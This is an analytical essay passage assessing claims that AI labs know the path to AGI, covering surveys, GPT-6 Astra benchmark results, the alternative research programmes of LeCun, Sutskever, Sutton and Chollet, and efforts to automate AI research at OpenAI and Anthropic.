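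McGrew's claim is much easier to test than Altman's, because he named the method and a date. A critic could refute him by pointing to a fourth basic idea that turned out to be necessary before 2035. However, the title goes further than he did. He was describing the concepts needed for more and more intelligence, and added, "maybe that's AGI, maybe it's something different". Someone who expected AI to stall well short of AGI could agree that no new basic idea would appear by 2035.

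McGrew argued mainly from experience. In 2020, just after training GPT-3, he and his colleagues thought the way ahead was "fairly obvious". They would scale up pretraining, add other kinds of input until a model could use a computer, and try using more compute for each answer. OpenAI went on to do all of this. The example is good evidence that insiders can sometimes see several years ahead, though McGrew was recalling an unpublished plan five years later. The plan also included an unsolved research problem, since nobody could have been sure in 2020 that OpenAI's reasoning method would work. OpenAI began developing the method in earnest in 2021 and did not release a reasoning model until 2024.

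McGrew conceded that the next steps in reasoning would be "a lot less obvious" and that there were "definitely things to be discovered", but he regarded these as refinements. He also thought that pretraining had reached diminishing returns and that its main use in 2025 would be to test better architectures. That was a fair description of 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. McGrew had listed pretraining among the right ingredients without foreseeing how important it would become again.

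### The objections of 2025

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, denied that AGI was "basically a solved problem", TIME reported. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran AI at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said categorical declarations seemed "ungrounded" to him because the uncertainty was so high. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, according to Fortune (2025).

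The broadest evidence of disagreement came in March 2025 from a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) includes a survey of 475 people, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 53% lived in North America. Van der Weij reports that only 19% worked for companies.

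The survey shows that Altman's confidence was unusual among researchers, but it conflicts with his claim less directly than it seems to. Altman had not written that scaling was enough. Respondents might also have taken "current approaches" to mean larger pretraining runs, or to include the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had just introduced, so they could agree about the facts and still give opposite answers. Academics could not see the companies' unpublished results, but they also had less to gain from optimism.

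The panel's list of what current systems lacked is more useful than the percentage, because people can check it later. The 24 researchers named long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of particular events, causal reasoning, and interaction with the physical world. Altman accepted part of this in August 2025, seven months after saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, when the company released GPT-5, its best model at the time. Milmo and Kerr (2025) reported in *‘It’s missing something’* that he called GPT-5 a significant step but said that it was "missing something". He gave continual learning as an example of an ability that AGI should have and GPT-5 lacked.

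Nobody appears to have repeated the AAAI's question since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. They were not judging whether the method would lead to AGI. Their answers suggest that many of them expected further progress, since people rarely want to stop something they think is stuck, but they could also have been worried about existing models. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed, among the main causes of disagreement about AGI, whether scaling would suffice or fundamentally new approaches would be needed.

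### Brockman and Huang in 2026

That same month Brockman declared the question settled, at least for "text models", by which he meant the whole GPT line, which also handles speech and images. "It is going to go to AGI", he told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He was explaining why OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, which used a different kind of model. The company did not have enough compute to develop both kinds.

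Brockman said the question had been "definitively answered", but his evidence was weaker than that. He cited a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and then got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. This is impressive, but it is evidence about physics, where people can check answers, and is only weak evidence about most paid work. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that a company in this field has to make a bet. He also said that pushing the GPT line further would take engineering and "further science and research". These are reasonable things to say about a promising research programme, but they do not fit well with his claim that the question was settled.

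Brockman's public statements about AGI varied around the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Fried reported that Brockman personally believed Astra had reached AGI. At the press briefing, according to Siegler, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He told Stratechery that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but said that it "hasn't played out like that at all". Altman was more guarded. He expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*.

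Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the least guarded claim, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He had an obvious interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells OpenAI the chips that it trains on. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Not all academics were sceptical, though. Duignan's *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* (2026) quotes a *Nature* article that said, months before Astra, that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved".

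If Brockman and Huang were right, Altman's claim came true within 20 months.

### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which has links to an annual research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either.

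Astra's scores were uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, far beyond what nearly all people could do. It was also capable at practical tasks but still failed many of them. It got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The society also found gaps in the evidence. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for two proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot account for. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other qualities that researchers have proposed. Several older tests need a body, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and another in which a robot has to study at a university like any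 other student.

The most important gap for Altman's claim is in AI's ability to do human jobs. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably, which is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Benchmark scores can't establish that share, since most jobs include tasks that no benchmark covers. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised a related objection, telling Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

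People also gave Astra credit for the work of other systems. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The society pointed out that Astra could not necessarily do on its own what several systems could do together.

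The critics' standards varied too. Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The list includes writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is fair, because almost no human could do eight of the ten. Astra may well have qualified as AGI if the standard was the median desk worker. But the published evidence did not show that it met the charter's definition, which is most plausibly the one Altman meant.

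### What researchers at Google DeepMind found missing

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, were less optimistic about the method in June 2026. They reported a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe of pretraining, further training and added tools is not enough for human-level AGI, and kept this view in a later revision of their paper.

They think the missing ingredients include nearly unlimited context (the material a model can consider at once), working memory, continual learning and reliable decisions in interactive environments. They describe these as evolutions of the current paradigm because large research communities are already working on them, and they say some will be necessary for AGI. By contrast, they consider paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture, almost impossible to predict.

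This disagrees with Altman less than the word "insufficient" suggests, because a company that knows which parts are missing and has teams working on each has the beginnings of a plan. Genewein and colleagues write that the architecture of a possible AGI is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". But researchers were still trying to identify missing parts as well as add them, so the list was incomplete. Nor has anyone shown that continual learning, for example, can be achieved through more work of the present kind. Genewein and colleagues cite no poll for the consensus they report, and they work for a competitor of OpenAI, though it uses much the same methods and would benefit equally if those methods were enough.

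Brockman rejected part of the list. He told Stratechery that as long as a system adapts to what people need, it matters little whether it remembers by changing its parameters or by writing notes. That dispute has led some researchers to pursue entirely different methods.

### Two predictions with dates

Altman's post contained one prediction with a date, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". He was partly right, in that OpenAI and its competitors released agents that year and programmers began to give them real tasks. Their effect on companies' output is much harder to find. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The sample was small and the tools soon improved, but the result is a reason not to assume that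 wide use means higher output.

OpenAI's own agents were behind at first. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company's models had excelled at programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real businesses use, and that OpenAI became serious about this only around mid-2025. In September 2026 he told Stratechery that programming had changed significantly "over the course of the year". Altman's forecast therefore fits 2026 better than 2025, and software better than other industries, though it was not strictly false because it said "may".

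Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the bolder prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He was wrong about the industry as a whole. In April 2025, Google's chief executive put the share at his company at somewhat more than 30%, so it would have had to almost triple by September. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure was already right within Anthropic. A year later, the company reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

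Going by the filing, the forecast came true about a year late, at one company where the conditions for it were unusually favourable. That is a much smaller error than in Simon's chess forecast, which was 30 years late. However, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900, the AI's share is 90%, even though the engineer writes as much as before. Someone also has to decide what to build and check that it works.

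### What OpenAI added after January 2025

If OpenAI knew how to build AGI in January 2025, its later work should look like development of known methods. The table lists the main publicly described changes, most of them at OpenAI. The last column is a judgement, and others might classify some changes differently.

| Change | What is public about it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Models use tools while they reason (o3, April 2025) | OpenAI wanted this when it trained o1, but needed about six months to make it work | Engineering towards a known aim |
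| Training on realistic programming work, from mid-2025 | A team looked for ways in which real projects differ from competitions and built practice environments | Mostly engineering |
| Far more training after pretraining | Across the field, these stages began to match or overtake pretraining in compute | Development of a known method |
| Models write notes to remember things | The technique worked much better than Brockman would have expected two years earlier | Simple technique, unexpected result |
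| A new pretrained model, code-named Spud (2026) | Brockman said that it drew on about two years of research | Research, with undisclosed content |

The note-taking shows how a plan can change without a new principle. Brockman recalled that two years before Astra, people at OpenAI would have said a model needs to take in extremely long texts at once. Notes and shorter texts turned out to go "unreasonably far". Much still depends on the software that carries information forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could keep only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

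During 2026, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show their models the right way to do particular tasks. When they tried Astra, they were also surprised to find that some of these instructions made it perform worse, because it could find better ways by itself.

Most of this work is experimental development by the OECD's definitions, and some is applied research. It looks closer to what Vincenti calls normal design than to radical design, since the known changes all build on a pretrained network improved by reinforcement learning. This supports McGrew's view, and by late 2026 nobody had publicly identified a fourth idea as basic as his three.

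The support is weaker than it looks, because the companies had largely stopped publishing their methods. McGrew said that people outside the leading laboratories were probably no longer seeing the new ideas in reasoning, and that academics sometimes rediscovered things OpenAI had found long before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but Brockman refused to discuss its architecture. He told Stratechery that whether an AI system is "a transformer or something else" is a detail. Although that is true for customers, the architecture is crucial to McGrew's claim because the transformer is one of his three breakthroughs, and outsiders would not necessarily know if OpenAI had replaced it.

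Brockman also said that progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and a series of paradigm shifts up close. Someone who believes this can be confident that AI will keep improving without knowing what the next shift will be. That confidence gives much less support to OpenAI's statement that it knew how to build AGI than does McGrew's expectation of no further shifts before 2035.

### Altman's claim by the five tests

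Altman's goal could be checked only in part, because the charter's definition of AGI requires evidence about jobs that nobody has collected. By January 2025 his principle had worked on problems with gradable answers, but nobody had shown that it could produce continual learning or the full range of human work. It later proved useful well beyond problems with gradable answers. Altman did not publish a list of what remained to be done or estimate the cost, though he guessed that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029. His forecast about agents was roughly a year too early. He had good grounds for saying that OpenAI's methods would soon produce far more capable systems, and many of his critics underestimated how capable those systems would be, but he did not have comparable grounds for saying that the methods would be enough for AGI.

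## Researchers who bet on a different method

Some of the best-known researchers who doubt OpenAI's approach helped invent its methods. Ilya Sutskever co-created AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. Yann LeCun designed the kind of network that American banks used for reading handwritten cheques. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta developed much of reinforcement learning, and François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. All four think language models lack something basic, but they disagree about what, and each has bet on his own method.

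### LeCun on learning by watching

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. He considers language models useful but thinks they will never reach real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In his view, people learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting in it, and most of that knowledge is never written down.

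LeCun put numbers on this in March 2024, in Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry some 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes by sight. That is 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which was about 2 × 10¹³ bytes and would take a person 170,000 years to read.

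Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. LeCun replies that a system learning without labels needs this repetition to find regularities. A stronger objection is that children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. They explore by touch and movement, which fits his view that interaction matters, but their example greatly weakens the 50-to-1 comparison.

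### How JEPA predicts and plans

LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, a model of how an environment changes that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Training one to predict every pixel of a video's next frame can produce impossible forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. If a ball on a ridge may roll left or right, the pixel forecast with the smallest average error shows a faint ball on both sides, which never happens. In its launch statement, reprinted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI therefore promises models that ignore unpredictable details.

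LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that stands for an input. A team at Meta that included LeCun described a version for video and robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns video into representations. During training, the researchers hide parts of each video, and a second network predicts the representations of the hidden parts from the visible ones.
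2. The encoder could cheat by giving every video the same representation, which would be easy to predict and useless. To discourage this, the target representations come from a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.
3. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on video of a robot arm. Given the current representation and an action, it predicts the representation of the next frame.
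4. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The software encodes the picture, tries many possible actions in the predictor, and picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The arm makes one move, and the software plans again.

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and the goal was (4, 3). If the predictor outputs (4, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) for three possible actions, their total differences from the goal are 3, 4 and 1, so the robot takes the third action.

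The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that the encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, and the robot predictor from less than 62 hours. The system controlled real robot arms without training on the particular task. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it down elsewhere, though people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages. This shows that LeCun's principle works on a small scale. He changes what the network has to predict but keeps much of the methods he criticises, since the robot predictor is a transformer and the encoder depends on large-scale pretraining.

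In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the present type as the central part of an AI system. FutureSearch estimates a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. It found that AMI had announced no model or benchmark result by mid-November 2026, and that AMI's managers did not expect a saleable product for about five years. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and language models complementary, a milder position than LeCun's.

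### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever argues that models generalise much worse than people do. He asked Patel to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does very well. The second student will probably have the better career, and models resemble the first. A model that wins competitions can still replace one bug with another when a user points it out, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

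People learn from far less data than language models do. A 15-year-old has heard and read perhaps 150 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. One explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, which weakens LeCun's frequent comparison of AI with learner drivers. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he infers that people have a better general way of learning. This is reasonable but not certain, because people may do mathematics with older abilities for language and space. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

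Sutskever keeps his method secret. The one clue he gave is a sense of how well a task is going, whose counterpart in reinforcement learning is called a value function. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game ends. But Sutskever told Patel that a value function only makes learning faster, so it can't be the whole missing principle.

He also argued that showing that a new idea works takes little compute. No experiment in the original transformer paper, for example, used more than 64 graphics processors. Patel asked how a small laboratory would know which of its 50 ideas was the next transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that small experiments understate the transformer's advantage, so this is a serious difficulty.

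SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested in Sutskever's company in July 2026 and agreed to supply about ten times as much compute, and that Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia saw the secret research before investing, so its $5 billion is some evidence that the work is good, though Nvidia also gains from having another customer for its chips. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that the company, with roughly 50 employees, had published no model, product or paper by 25 November.

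### Sutton on learning from experience

People often cite Sutton in favour of scaling. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in September 2025 he told Patel that language models were a dead end because they learn from what people have written, which teaches them what a person would probably say next rather than what will happen next. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, but gives no date.

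Reinforcement learning partly addresses Sutton's objection, since a model does learn from the consequence when a program it writes fails. But this learning normally stops before customers use the model, and he wants it to continue for as long as the system runs.

Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for options and knowledge. Suppose a household robot notices that doors can be open or closed. It sets itself the problem of opening one and learns a way to do it, which he calls an option. It also learns what usually follows, such as being able to reach the next room. It uses this knowledge to plan longer tasks, such as fetching a cup, and these give it new things to notice and new problems to set itself.

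Much of OaK depends on networks that can keep learning indefinitely, which present networks do badly. Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers. Besides forgetting old tasks, it was losing its ability to learn new ones. In their experiments, they largely prevented this loss by continually resetting a few of the least useful units. That is progress on one component, but nobody has built a complete OaK agent that learns anything like the range of things an animal does.

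### Chollet and programs that explain examples

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can acquire it with enough practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

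Chollet's method is program synthesis, searching for a short program that accounts for a few examples. If 2 becomes 5, 3 becomes 7 and 10 becomes 21, the program "double it and add 1" fits all three and works for any other number. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, the same problem that defeated the General Problem Solver. With eight possible operations at each step, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, programs of ten steps. Chollet and Knoop's company, Ndea, wants to use a neural network to guide the search. If the network narrows each choice to the two most promising operations, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, programs remain.

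Chollet's tests have had more influence than his method. ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series, consists of simple games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI score at one point was 1.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026, but its score depended on whether the software carried over only the notes the model wrote from one move to the next, as in the standard setup, or its hidden reasoning as well.

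| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it solved a game. But Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize itself published this result, which contradicted its forecast. It also repeated its earlier warning that a full score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

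Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a program for a maze game, added rules for guards and patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. This is close to the program synthesis that Chollet favours. ARC Prize describes the result as a symbolic world model, which LeCun also considers essential. Astra's success supports both researchers' view of what a general system has to do, but it weakens their case for a separate method, because OpenAI built Astra by developing the GPT line.

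### How their earlier predictions turned out

In *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. The following year, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. LeCun was probably right that few people had written the rule down, but a model can infer it from many descriptions of trays, carts and spilled drinks.

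| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no language model will learn the moved-table rule from text | Wrong within about a year |
| LeCun, 2023: mistakes pile up in long answers, and only a major redesign can fix this | Wrong as stated, since reasoning models solve hard problems with very long answers |
| Chollet, 2024: larger language models alone will not solve the first ARC test | Partly right: OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% that December, but with reinforcement learning and long reasoning |
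| ARC Prize, 2026: AI will need many more actions than people in new games | Wrong within months |
| Sutskever, 2025: present methods will improve for a time, then "peter out" | No sign of it yet, but he gave no date |

LeCun argued mathematically that long answers are likely to go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of permanently taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.1% and *n* = 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. The formula is right, but the assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake is wrong, because reasoning models often notice an error and go back to fix it.

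His claims about physical skills have held up better. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as asking why AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear the dinner table in one go, as a ten-year-old can. No system had publicly done either by late 2026. The dissenters have been wrong mainly about what models could learn from text and graded problems, and much less about what they could learn from a little physical experience.

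### Which missing pieces are still missing

The table lists the five abilities that the AAAI panel found missing in March 2025 and two more that the dissenters stress: reliability and learning from few examples. The verdicts are judgements that depend on how high a standard one sets for each ability.

| Missing piece | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Largely solved for software and mathematics; open for work whose progress nobody can easily grade |
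| Continual learning | Bypassed with notes and saved reasoning; open if the network itself has to change |
| Structured memory of particular events | Bypassed by software that stores records for the model to look up |
| Causal reasoning | Solved in small worlds with fixed rules; uneven elsewhere |
| Interaction with the physical world | Open |
| Learning from few examples | Solved for short games; open for training, which still takes far more data than a person gets |
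| Reliability | Open: Astra still failed over a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 |

The large laboratories made this progress with bigger training runs, reinforcement learning and better software around the model, and none of it came from JEPA, OaK or Ndea's program synthesis. But the table doesn't show that the laboratories are close to AGI, because a workaround that succeeds in a week-long programming project may fail in a job that lasts for years.

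### Notes or a changing network

The dispute over continual learning is about whether such a bypass is good enough. Both sides want a system that gets better at a job by doing it. Sutskever compares the system he has in mind to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of it could learn different jobs and pool what they learned.

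OpenAI's leaders think they are already on the way to continual learning. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said in the interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that he was "a little confused" by the new laboratories founded to solve it. He considers in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, a form of continual learning. He thinks larger models and reinforcement learning have done most to improve it, though he expects further ideas to help. Brockman considers the form of a model's memory a detail. He told Stratechery that it could be parameters, notes, which have been surprisingly successful, or "soft tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of words.

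Astra's game results partly support each side. Its parameters did not change while it played, yet it learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. However, at low effort it scored 98.0% with its reasoning preserved and 17.5% with only its notes, so the notes left out much of what it needed.

A game is also short compared with a job. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words a day at work takes in about 5 million in a year. A model that can consider a million tokens at once would have to summarise most of that or leave it out. Some skills are also hard to put into words, like the steelmakers' know-how that interested Polanyi. A violinist cannot teach a beginner to bow by leaving written notes. But a network that keeps changing can forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones, as Sutton's experiments showed. Its makers would also have to keep testing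 whether it was still safe.

We would learn more from a long trial than from the argument over definitions. An employer could give a new graduate and a model with fixed parameters the same unfamiliar job for a year, and measure how much each improved between the sixth and twelfth months. If the model improved as much as the graduate, Brockman would be right that the mechanism is a detail. If the model stopped improving once its notes grew long, Sutskever and Sutton would have good evidence that something is missing.

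### What robots and cars could show

Driving would be a good test of LeCun's and Sutskever's views, provided the comparison is fair. A 17-year-old who starts driving lessons has been awake for about 100,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from ten times as much video, so a system like it would have watched enough. If it could pass a driving test after 20 hours at the wheel, that would strongly support LeCun. Driverless taxis don't settle the question, because Waymo's had driven more than 100 million miles by mid-2025, which is over 3 million hours at 30 miles an hour, and they also rely on detailed maps.

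Robots could provide evidence sooner, and some results already favour the other side. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. The company had started with a network pretrained on text and images and added about 400 hours of data from mobile robots. The most useful experiment would train a system of this kind and a JEPA system on the same robot data, then count how many demonstrations each needed to learn a new chore. LeCun's case would be much stronger if JEPA needed one demonstration and its rival needed 50. Sutton's case would instead need a robot that kept improving for months in one house without anybody retraining it.

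### The four bets by the five tests

Chollet's goal is the easiest to check, although ARC Prize has to design a new test each time AI masters the old one. LeCun has shown his principle working on simple movements, Chollet's principle works on small puzzles, and Sutton has tested parts of his. Sutskever has shown the public nothing. Sutton has given the most complete list of what remains to be done, but he has no solution for several items on it. The four researchers' forecasts about language models mostly failed, and they have made few forecasts about their own systems. None of them has published a usable estimate of cost, and Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years is too wide for planning.

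These researchers have diagnoses and research programmes, but no known path. LeCun comes nearest to one, because other researchers can repeat his robot experiment. But much like Simon and Newell in 1957, he has a method that works on simple tasks, and nobody has shown that a system that predicts where a cup will go can be developed into one that drafts a sick-leave policy.

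## Plans to have AI do the research

LeCun, Sutskever, Sutton and Chollet are each looking for something that language models lack. If an AI system could do AI research, it could search for the missing ideas for them, and nobody would need to know the path to AGI in advance. This hope dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Lenat also planned for Cyc to make discoveries in its final stage, which it never reached. OpenAI has set a date for something similar.

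### OpenAI's two dates

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he warned that it might "totally fail". The following September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is supposed to work under human supervision and make progress on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

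OpenAI's definition of an intern does not include a success rate, so a system that finishes one in ten three-day tasks could meet it, as could one that finishes nine in ten. OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This is compatible with "human direction", and most human interns need help too, but OpenAI itself set the standard and judged that it had met it.

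A schedule like this can make building an automated researcher close to engineering, but nobody can plan what it will discover.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a day and one experiment in a thousand would reveal the idea it needs. It will find the idea in about ten days on average. If the figure is one in a million, the average wait is 27 years, or just under three if AI makes the laboratory ten times as fast. If all the experiments concern the wrong kind of system, speed won't help. An automated researcher could therefore shorten the search greatly, but nobody could say how long it would take.

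The plan might also require the discoveries it is meant to make. If good research depends on continual learning, for example, OpenAI has to solve continual learning before it can have a good automated researcher. The plan avoids this circularity only if present methods can produce a researcher good enough to discover the rest, so AI's current contribution to research matters a great deal.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

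OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. By mid-August 2026, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These figures measure how much AI goes into research rather than the results, so an inefficient agent would raise them as much as a very capable one.

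Success rates are more informative. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

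OpenAI's September post explained how it makes such estimates. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If it did the same in November, and 30 of every 100 tasks had an uncertain outcome, then a 46% success rate on the other 70 would mean 32 known successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. They may get better at picking suitable ones, which raises the rate, or become more ambitious, which lowers it. Much stronger models came out between March and October, so most of the increase is probably real.

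The September post also reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and that people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is valuable work, but somebody else had already chosen the question and found the answer.

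### Anthropic's estimate and METR's investigation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. "Leads", the second-highest rating, means that AI does most of the task from general instructions while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated at least collaborative, and none was rated fully autonomous.

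A share like this can rise sharply even if AI improves steadily, because many tasks may move from one rating to the next at about the same time. Claude also graded its own performance, and Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to check such figures.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that staff of METR, an outside organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from August to October and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

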